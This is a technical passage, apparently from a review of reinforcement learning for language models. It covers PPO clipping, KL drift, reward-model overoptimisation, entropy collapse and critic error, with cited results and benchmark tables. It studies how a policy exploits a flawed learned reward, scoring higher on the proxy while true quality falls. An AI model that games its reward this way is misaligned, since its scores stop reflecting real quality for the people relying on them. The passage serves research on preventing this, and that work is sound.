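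PPO runs on language models can look more like the first case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, without a KL penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. The paper notes that PPO restrains each update, which makes this growth much slower if the implementation is well tuned. The KL can still grow just as large in a longer run.

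### Why clipping does not bound a single update

Real updates often go past the 20% limit, although the table assumes that they all stop there. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO on control tasks and found ratios above 4 on almost every task, when the upper limit was 1.2. In a count across a million samples, when an action was already past the limit, the rest of the batch was pushing it further out 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

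A ratio within the clipping range also doesn't guarantee that the new policy is close to the old one, because PPO computes the ratio only for the sampled token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the first. An update could leave that token at 0.5, raise the second to almost 0.5 and cut the third to one in a million. The sampled ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL from the old policy to the new one would be 2.29, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches 0.

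*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that this divergence cannot exceed −log 0.8, or about 0.22, if the ratio of every possible token stays above 0.8, whether or not the policy sampled that token. Clipping alone does not ensure that condition.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) offer some evidence from language models in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using a learned reward model and the critic-free algorithm RLOO. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The KL between successive policies then kept growing, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised when they narrowed the clipping range to 0.0001. With the KL penalty, the KL between successive policies stayed bounded at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

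Their explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and so pulls it back, which the entropy bonus does not do. The experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the bonus itself probably contributed to the instability. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model. Each configuration was also run only once.

### Representation collapse

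Clipping can fail much more completely when the policy network loses its ability to distinguish between states. Moalla, Miele and colleagues studied this in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), using PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per setting. They tracked the rank of the network's last hidden layer, measured as the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its activations.

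The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot configurations (four tasks, each with two activation functions). More passes over each batch made the rank decline sooner. Performance eventually collapsed in three games and three robot tasks, around when the rank did.

Clipping relies on the assumption that an update for one state hardly affects the others. When most neurons are inactive, the network produces nearly the same activations for every state, so a gradient step for one state shifts the action probabilities in all of them. Moalla and colleagues found that probability ratios fell far below the clipping range around the time the policy collapsed. The policy ended with the same nearly uniform distribution in every state, so it no longer responded to events in the game. Its entropy was high, unlike in entropy collapse. It could not recover because the network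 had also lost much of its capacity to learn new targets.

Adding a loss that penalised changes in the hidden layer between successive policies prevented the collapse in two of the games. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in language models, because these networks were small and had no Transformer or normalisation layers. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens produce almost identical gradients, which makes such interference plausible, but they measured this in the critic.

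### How drift makes the reward less reliable

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. On text like its training data, these errors may roughly cancel, but optimisation favours overrated responses over underrated ones, so the average score rises partly because of the errors. Drift makes this worse by moving the policy towards text for which the reward model had little training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

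Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a bound on the resulting error. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one, both between 0 and 1. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses that trained the reward model, and $D_\theta$ the one that the current policy produces. Then

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[\hat r - r^*]\Big| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

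The last factor is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution. The factor before it, the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. It is the root mean square of the ratio $D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$ under the training distribution. The bound follows from writing the policy's average error as a weighted average over that distribution, with this ratio as the weight, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

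The coverage coefficient can grow quickly. Suppose the reward model correctly scores every response to a prompt except one, which it scores 1 although its true reward is 0. If the reference generates that response once in a thousand samples, the typical training error is only 0.032. A policy that has learned to generate it half the time has a coverage coefficient of 15.8, so the bound is 0.5. The actual overestimate is also 0.5, since half the policy's responses are overrated by 1. The reverse KL of this policy is only 2.8.

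The coefficient also grows with response length. If the mean square of the probability ratio is 1.01 at every token, the coefficient is 2.7 for a 200-token response and about 145 for a 1,000-token one. Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so a coefficient of 145 makes the bound uninformative unless the training error is tiny.

The bound describes the worst case, so it does not predict whether the policy will reach the reward model's errors. A policy can move far from its reference and still produce text that the reward model scores correctly. The bound also requires the training distribution to assign some probability to every response the policy can produce. Tang and colleagues point out that preference data resembling the policy's current responses would lower the coefficient.

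### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers so that they could measure overoptimisation without paying for labels throughout training. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

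They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha'-\beta' d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. The PPO curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e\,d^*$, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did in these runs, a policy that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. The formula cannot hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

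Larger reward models delayed and softened the decline. Policy size made little difference to where the decline began, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so the same KL value can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given KL, but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their hyperparameters.

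Normally distributed noise in the reward model that is independent of true quality cannot by itself explain the decline. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, each point gained in proxy score brings half a point of real improvement, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution, although heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause.

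Their analysis also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh responses as the policy moves would help. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, dividing a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. They did not test this prediction.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The curve also appears in methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

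How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data trained the reward model. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

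$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Under this rule, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL.

Aouad and colleagues measured how the highest gold score each proxy reached depended on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score. It fit clearly better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy they could not distinguish it statistically from $\log M$.

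The theory explains why the gold score has a ceiling but not why it declines, because the proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates KL-penalised training, but not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs much more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so the rule does not directly give a safe KL value for a PPO run.

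Other results suggest that no single value exists. *APLOT* (2025) reports a reward model whose gold score was still rising at the highest KL in a best-of-$n$ test. Çağatan and Akgün found that their 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values where the smaller and larger models did not. This conflicts with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, but they ran each configuration only once, so the result could be due to chance.

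### Which distance developers limit now

With verifiable rewards, there is much less reason to stay close to the reference. Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two other examples of training without a KL term, both from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models using PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. Yu and colleagues removed the term from GRPO-style training, arguing that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. For learned rewards, the 2026 paper argues that a KL limit only restricts the search for responses that score well on a flawed reward, and that correcting the reward would be more direct.

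A policy trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily keep drifting from its reference. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a KL coefficient of 0. Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbed, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. Lambert also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. In their experiments, the KL from the original model predicted how much the trained model forgot, so drift can be harmful even when there is no reward model to exploit.

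By 2026, developers of tool-using models had largely replaced distance from the reference policy with a different distance. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the reference penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI used neither a penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to K3. In TMax, a terminal-agent project that Lambert worked on, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out.

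The main concern in these runs is the gap between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the text. An episode with more than 20 turns can span several weight updates, and the generation software may compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, training was stable below 5 assistant turns and became less stable beyond 10.

PPO's ratio is a poor measure of this gap. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that ratio limits restrict unlikely tokens too much and likely ones too little. A 20% limit stops a token with probability 0.001 after a rise of 0.0002, but lets a token at 0.9 rise to 1, a ratio of only 1.11. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the divergence between the sampling policy and the current one. The simplest version of their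 method, DPPO, masks a token out of the gradient if its probability has moved by more than a fixed amount since sampling and the update would push it further. They report faster and more stable training than with GRPO. Lambert describes similar masks in GLM-5 and Kimi.

Like clipping, these masks measure distance from the policy that generated the text, so they do not limit how far the policy drifts from the reference over many updates. In training with a learned reward, the policy could still drift far enough to overoptimise that reward.

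## Why the policy's entropy falls

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, often within the first few hundred updates. Drift alone doesn't require this, since a policy can move far from its reference and still spread its probability just as widely over a different set of responses. Entropy falls mainly because the tokens a policy already favours tend to have positive advantages. Clipping and sampling noise can add to the effect. Almost all the measurements come from critic-free training on mathematics or code, with verifiable rewards and usually no KL penalty.

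### Entropy change as a covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for the entropy change in a single update, adapting an analysis that Jiacai Liu had published earlier that year. At each position in a response, the network gives every token $a$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_a$, called its logit. (This is a different use of the word from the log-odds in TPPO's critic.) The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

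$$\pi_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Raising one logit makes its token more likely and takes probability from all the others in proportion. Differentiating the entropy $H$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi_a\,(\log\pi_a+H).$$

For a small update that changes every logit by some amount $\Delta z_a$, the total is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H)\,\Delta z_a=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\big).$$

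The last step holds because the average of $\log\pi_a$ under the policy is $-H$. Entropy therefore falls when logits rise mostly for tokens that were already likely.

The advantages determine which logits rise. With learning rate $\eta$ and exact advantages $A_a$, an ordinary policy gradient step changes the logit of action $a$ by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, where $\pi_a$ is the action's probability. The natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the parameters, changes the logit by $\eta A_a$.

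In a hypothetical example, three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first token gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the first has an advantage of 0.3 and the others have −0.7. A natural gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ then raises the first token's logit by 0.5 relative to the others. If only the third token gets the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the same step raises the third token's logit by 0.5 relative to the others.

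| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After rewarding token 1 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| After rewarding token 3 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

The formula predicts changes of −0.156 and +0.075, close to the actual −0.161 and +0.077. Raising a single logit lowers entropy whenever the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. A penalty pushes the token's logit down, which raises entropy if the token is likely and lowers it if the token is unlikely.

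Entropy falls because a pretrained model's likely tokens are more often the right ones, not because the formula requires it to fall. Cui and colleagues found a larger covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the model's confidence predicts the correct answer less reliably.

To check the formula, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using unclipped updates. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, both large at the start and smaller later, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the entropy change the formula predicts than for its exact size, because the derivation gives every token in every state its own adjustable logit, whereas a real network shares its weights across all of them. The experiment also treated a whole response as one action.

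### The trade between entropy and accuracy

In the same project, Cui and colleagues measured how quickly entropy falls. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards. They used GRPO in most runs and compared it with other critic-free algorithms, including RLOO and PRIME. They set the KL coefficient to 0.

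Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the accuracy gained. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

Plotting validation accuracy $R$ against entropy gave a smooth curve for each model:

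$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The highest accuracy the formula allows is $b-a$, when the entropy is zero and $e^H$ equals 1. With invented coefficients of $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, accuracy would be 30% at an entropy of 0.69 and would reach its maximum of 50% at an entropy of zero.

By fitting the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Changing the algorithm for Qwen2.5-7B left the curve almost the same. The coefficients differed with the training data and, within the Qwen2.5 family, changed smoothly with model size.

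### Whether lost entropy limits accuracy

Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade, in which the policy gives up entropy to gain accuracy until no entropy is left. A good fit cannot establish this, because entropy and accuracy each move in one direction and then level off, and a curve with two free coefficients will often fit such data well even if neither causes the other. The exponential form is also hard to distinguish from a linear one at low entropy. For example, $e^H$ is almost a straight line between $H = 0$ and $H = 0.25$.

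Some of the causation probably runs the other way, from accuracy to entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a policy's whole responses to a prompt into parts. If $\rho$ is the probability of a correct response, then

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-},$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and incorrect responses, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the correct-or-incorrect outcome, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments incorrect responses were usually several times more varied than correct ones. Suppose $H^{+}$ is 20 and $H^{-}$ is 60. When accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 32.6, although the correct responses are exactly as varied as before. This kind of decline needs no remedy. The harmful kind is a fall in $H^{+}$, which an average over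 all tokens cannot distinguish from it.

Experiments that intervene on entropy test more directly whether low entropy limits accuracy, and their results are mixed. Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a loss term that rewards a more spread-out distribution. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 held it steady without improving accuracy over the baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. If low entropy were the only obstacle, at least one of these interventions should have improved accuracy. Some of their other methods for raising entropy did, but Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and performance.

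They also say the curve may not be universal, since other models and off-policy training have shown different patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, likewise describes some low-entropy runs as productive.

### How clipping shifts entropy

PPO's clipping also changes entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed this with random rewards. Such rewards are unrelated to what the policy writes, so the covariance averages zero and, to a first approximation, any steady change in entropy comes from clipping.

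The effect arises because language models usually put most of the probability on a single token. In a Qwen2.5-3B model that Park and colleagues trained, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of the states visited before training and in 92% after 360 steps. Suppose an update lowers such a token's probability from 0.98 to 0.97. Its ratio is about 0.99, well above the lower limit of 0.8. The probability left for all the other tokens grows from 0.02 to 0.03, so their ratios average 1.5, well above the upper limit of 1.2. If the likely token's probability rises to 0.99 instead, the others' ratios average 0.5, below the lower limit. Rare tokens therefore reach the limits far more easily than likely ones.

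PPO's upper clipping limit pushes entropy down because it blocks further updates that would make rare tokens more likely. The lower limit pushes entropy up because it blocks updates that would make rare tokens even rarer. Neither effect appeared with a randomly initialised model, whose distribution is close to uniform.

With random rewards and both clipping limits set to the usual 20%, the upper limit affected entropy more than the lower one, so entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Park and colleagues suggest that this fall may be the main effect of training on random rewards, which had improved Qwen models' benchmark scores in earlier work.

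They also tested a single update under realistic conditions. Starting from identical copies of a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimiser, they changed only which limits were active. With true rewards, turning on the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. This shows that the limits move entropy in the predicted directions for a real network and optimiser, which the mathematical proof does not cover.

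*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that training on random rewards can raise the entropy of a policy with a sufficiently skewed distribution, even without clipping. Park and colleagues' first-order analysis would not capture any such effect, because it predicts no change without clipping.

With true rewards, clipping only partly explains the fall in entropy, which can collapse without any clipping. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy was higher than with it but still declined. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO, with eight updates per batch, to a version with only one, where clipping has no effect. In both versions, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon approached zero.

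### Entropy flow

To study the early drop, Xu and colleagues estimated how much each sampled token's update changed entropy. Tokens whose updates lowered entropy dominated during the first 50 steps, and the net change then approached zero as entropy levelled off. In runs with a raised upper clipping limit, tokens clipped at that limit tended to be the kind that raise entropy, and tokens clipped at the lower limit tended to be the kind that lower it, as the clipping theory predicts.

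This "entropy flow" describes the collapse more than it explains it, since entropy can only fall if the decreases outweigh the increases. The covariance between probability and advantage still explains the imbalance. The token-level estimates are useful mainly because an algorithm can act on them.

### How sampling noise accumulates

A long training run may lose entropy even if no response is better than any other. Huang and colleagues studied a policy that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on all of them equally. The average update is zero because the policy is learning its own distribution. But any one sample contains some responses too often and others too rarely, and training on it slightly changes the policy that produces the next sample.

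Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5, and sampling noise is equally likely to move the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6. Each response's average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. After another step of 0.1, equally likely in either direction, the average entropy is 0.652. A later step can undo an earlier one, but entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the losses outweigh the recoveries on average.

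Huang and colleagues then gave every response a reward of −1. Entropy fell, even though likely responses received most of the penalties, which suggests that entropy should rise. Their theory predicts the fall because the updates still average zero and still contain noise.

The proof requires entropy to be concave in the network's parameters as well. For a policy with two tokens and a single adjustable logit, this holds only while the likelier token's probability is below about 0.82. Above that point, zero-mean noise in the logit raises entropy on average. At most token positions, a language model gives its top token a higher probability than that, so the condition could fail often. However, shared weights and whole-response entropy make the real case harder to analyse.

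In reinforcement learning, the corresponding concern is the variety of correct responses. With a reward of 0 or 1, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative shares and $H^{+}$ stay the same. Sampling noise disturbs those shares. Each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, so the distribution that training aims for can itself degrade over a long run.

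The evidence that accumulated gradient noise lowers entropy in reinforcement learning is indirect. Huang and colleagues found that advantage estimates that reduce gradient noise also slowed the fall in entropy, with a similar final reward on the training data. This is consistent with noise lowering entropy, but noise may not be the only cause, because changing the advantage estimate also changes which responses an update reinforces or suppresses.

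### Raising the upper limit

The simplest remedy, known as clip-higher, is to raise only the upper clipping limit. Yu and colleagues' DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises it from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 0.9 is unaffected, because even a 20% rise would take its probability above 1.

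Park and colleagues tested a more extreme version on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by removing one limit at a time. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and measured both average accuracy and pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs:

| Clipping | pass@32 (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
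|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the upper limit helped the policy solve more problems at least once but hardly changed its average accuracy. In a separate test of 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy correlated with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that accuracy suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. It suggests that an overly random policy rarely produces a correct answer to learn from. Small changes in the limits can move a run from one problem to the other. A lower limit of 10% made entropy rise throughout training, while 20% or more drove it rapidly towards zero.

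### Restraining the tokens that matter most

A few tokens account for much of the effect. When Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance at the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They proposed two methods that limit updates only on tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-covariance tokens, equal to 0.02% of all tokens, and removes them from the gradient. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance when the policy moves away from the one that generated the text. The penalty applies to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion one.

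The score that selects these tokens only approximates the covariance in the theory, which compares alternative tokens in the same state. The methods instead compare sampled tokens across the whole batch, so a token can get a high score because it appeared in an easy context, even if no alternative had much probability.

Cui and colleagues compared both methods with GRPO and clip-higher on seven mathematics benchmarks:

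| Method | 7B model, average (%) | 32B model, average (%) | 32B model, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

The averages are the paper's own and differ by up to 1.3 points from plain averages of its seven benchmark scores. Clip-Cov is slightly ahead of KL-Cov on the plain averages for the smaller model, but both still beat GRPO at each size. KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times higher than GRPO's when GRPO's had levelled off. Clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy at first but later became unstable.

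Cui and colleagues conclude that their methods let the policy escape entropy collapse. However, *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not prevent it in every run.

### Adjusting the pressure during training

A fixed entropy coefficient may suit one stage of training but not another. Other areas of reinforcement learning often use an adaptive coefficient, which strengthens the entropy bonus when entropy is below a target and weakens it when entropy is above the target. Someone still has to choose the target, however, and Cui and colleagues consider it an open question whether an optimal entropy exists.

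Adaptive clipping applies a similar idea without a bonus. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) changes the clipping threshold during training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its methods had lower rewards than GRPO and clip-higher early in training and higher rewards later. Halfway through, all methods had similar accuracy on a single attempt, but the adaptive ones solved more problems when allowed several attempts.

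*CE-GPPO* (2025) keeps part of the gradient that clipping normally discards. Changing that amount midway through a run turned a slight rise in entropy into a gradual decline, and performance improved further. This supports exploring early and letting the policy become more certain later.

### Balancing the entropy flow

OPEFO, the method proposed by Xu and colleagues, adjusts itself at every batch. If $I$ is the total estimated increase in entropy and $D$ the total decrease, it calculates

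$$\kappa=\frac{D-I}{D+I},$$

then multiplies entropy-raising updates by $1+\kappa$ and entropy-lowering ones by $1-\kappa$. With $D=3$ and $I=1$, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO kept entropy stable and had the highest accuracy across six benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024, pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
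| GRPO | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 60.1 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 62.4 |

In these results, higher entropy did not always come with a higher pass@32. Entropy collapsed in both versions of GRPO, but both had a higher pass@32 than clip-higher. The entropy bonus made entropy grow out of control after about 400 steps and had the lowest pass@32. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

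The fairest comparison for OPEFO is GRPO with one update per batch, because it uses the same update schedule and learning rate. The two differ by 2.3 points, and the cause is unclear. The paper reports that $\kappa$ averaged only 0.001 over training, so OPEFO typically changed the size of updates by about 0.1%. Fixing $\kappa$ at that value gave a score of 49.8%. The paper presents this as an improvement, but its ablation table lists one-update GRPO at 45.5%, which is ordinary GRPO's score in the main results. The main results list one-update GRPO at 50.1%, so the fixed coefficient brought no gain over it. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks, which makes every method look better and can hide a collapse late in training.

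### Preserving variety among correct answers

Huang and colleagues target $H^{+}$ directly with a conditional KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference only on correct responses. There is no penalty if every correct response becomes twice as likely, but if one response's probability grows much more than the others', that response's reward falls. An ordinary KL penalty would apply in both cases.

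Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems. The conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct responses. Training without any penalty gave higher accuracy on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. The method requires responses to be clearly correct or incorrect. Applying it to a reward model's graded scores requires an extension, which Huang and colleagues outline but do not make the focus of their experiments.

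### Entropy in PPO with a reward model

None of these experiments trains a PPO critic against a learned reward model, so entropy could fall at a quite different rate in ordinary RLHF. The covariance formula should still apply, because it depends on the advantages and not on how the algorithm estimates them.

In RLHF, the KL penalty lowers the advantage of a token that has become more likely than under the reference, which counteracts part of the covariance. But with $\beta$ at 0.05, a token that is 10% more likely lowers the reward by only about 0.005 points. A learned reward could also keep narrowing the policy for longer than a reward for correct answers. GRPO stops learning from a maths problem once every response to it is correct, but a reward model can keep scoring one good response above another.

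How well each remedy works also depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. With one step per batch, as in the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues, raising the upper limit would change nothing. KL-Cov would not help either, because its penalty has no gradient while the current policy is still the one that generated the text. Clip-Cov and OPEFO could still work, because they remove or rescale a token's update even on the first step.

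## How the three failures feed one another

Maity describes a feedback loop that begins when the critic overestimates values, which inflates the advantages and makes the policy's updates too aggressive. Adding the usual accounts of drift and entropy would complete the loop. The distorted advantages would push the policy away from its reference, so the critic and the reward model would have to score unfamiliar text. Repeatedly rewarding the same kinds of text would lower the policy's entropy, and its samples would then become too similar to expose the errors. Experiments support some of these links much better than others.

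### From critic error to drift

Maity's algorithm computes the advantage as the normalised reward minus the critic's prediction, so an overestimate makes the advantage smaller. This contradicts his claim that an overestimating critic amplifies the signal when a response scores unusually well. If a response earns 2 and the correct prediction is 0.5, the advantage should be 1.5, but a critic that predicts 1 reduces it to 1. An underestimate would amplify the outlier. Overestimation can inflate an advantage only through bootstrapping, when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic overrates the state that a token leads to.

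Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, studied this feedback mathematically. In their model, critic errors bias the policy's updates, and each policy update changes the returns that the critic has to predict. They prove upper bounds on how far the policy is from a stationary point and how far the critic is from its target. Both bounds contain the factor $1/(1-q)$, where, without discounting,

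$$q\propto\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{policy}}}{\eta_{\text{critic}}}\right)^2\left(1-\lambda^{H-1}\right)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $H$ is the number of tokens in the response. The factor is 2 when $q$ is 0.5 and 10 when $q$ is 0.9. Halving the policy's learning rate cuts $q$ to a quarter of its value.

The last term shows how much the feedback depends on bootstrapping. It is 0 at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.95$, it is already about 0.99 for a 100-token response. At $\lambda=0.999888$, the value Venkatraman and colleagues preferred, it is about 0.36 for an 8,192-token response.

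The bounds hold if $q$ is below 1, but a run with a larger $q$ does not necessarily diverge. The theory also assumes that the critic can represent the true values and that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability. One error term can grow with the inverse square of that minimum, so the guarantee weakens as a policy narrows. Su and colleagues tested the mechanism only on very small problems. On an eight-step chain, with 64 updates per batch, critic error disturbed the clipped updates about five times as much with a slow critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect.

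The best evidence from language models is the collapse in response length that Yuan and colleagues traced to their critic. It shows that critic error can move a policy in a direction the reward did not favor. But this critic's value estimates started too low, so the collapse does not show that overestimation has the same effect. Yuan and colleagues measured the change as response length and accuracy, not as KL divergence from the reference policy.

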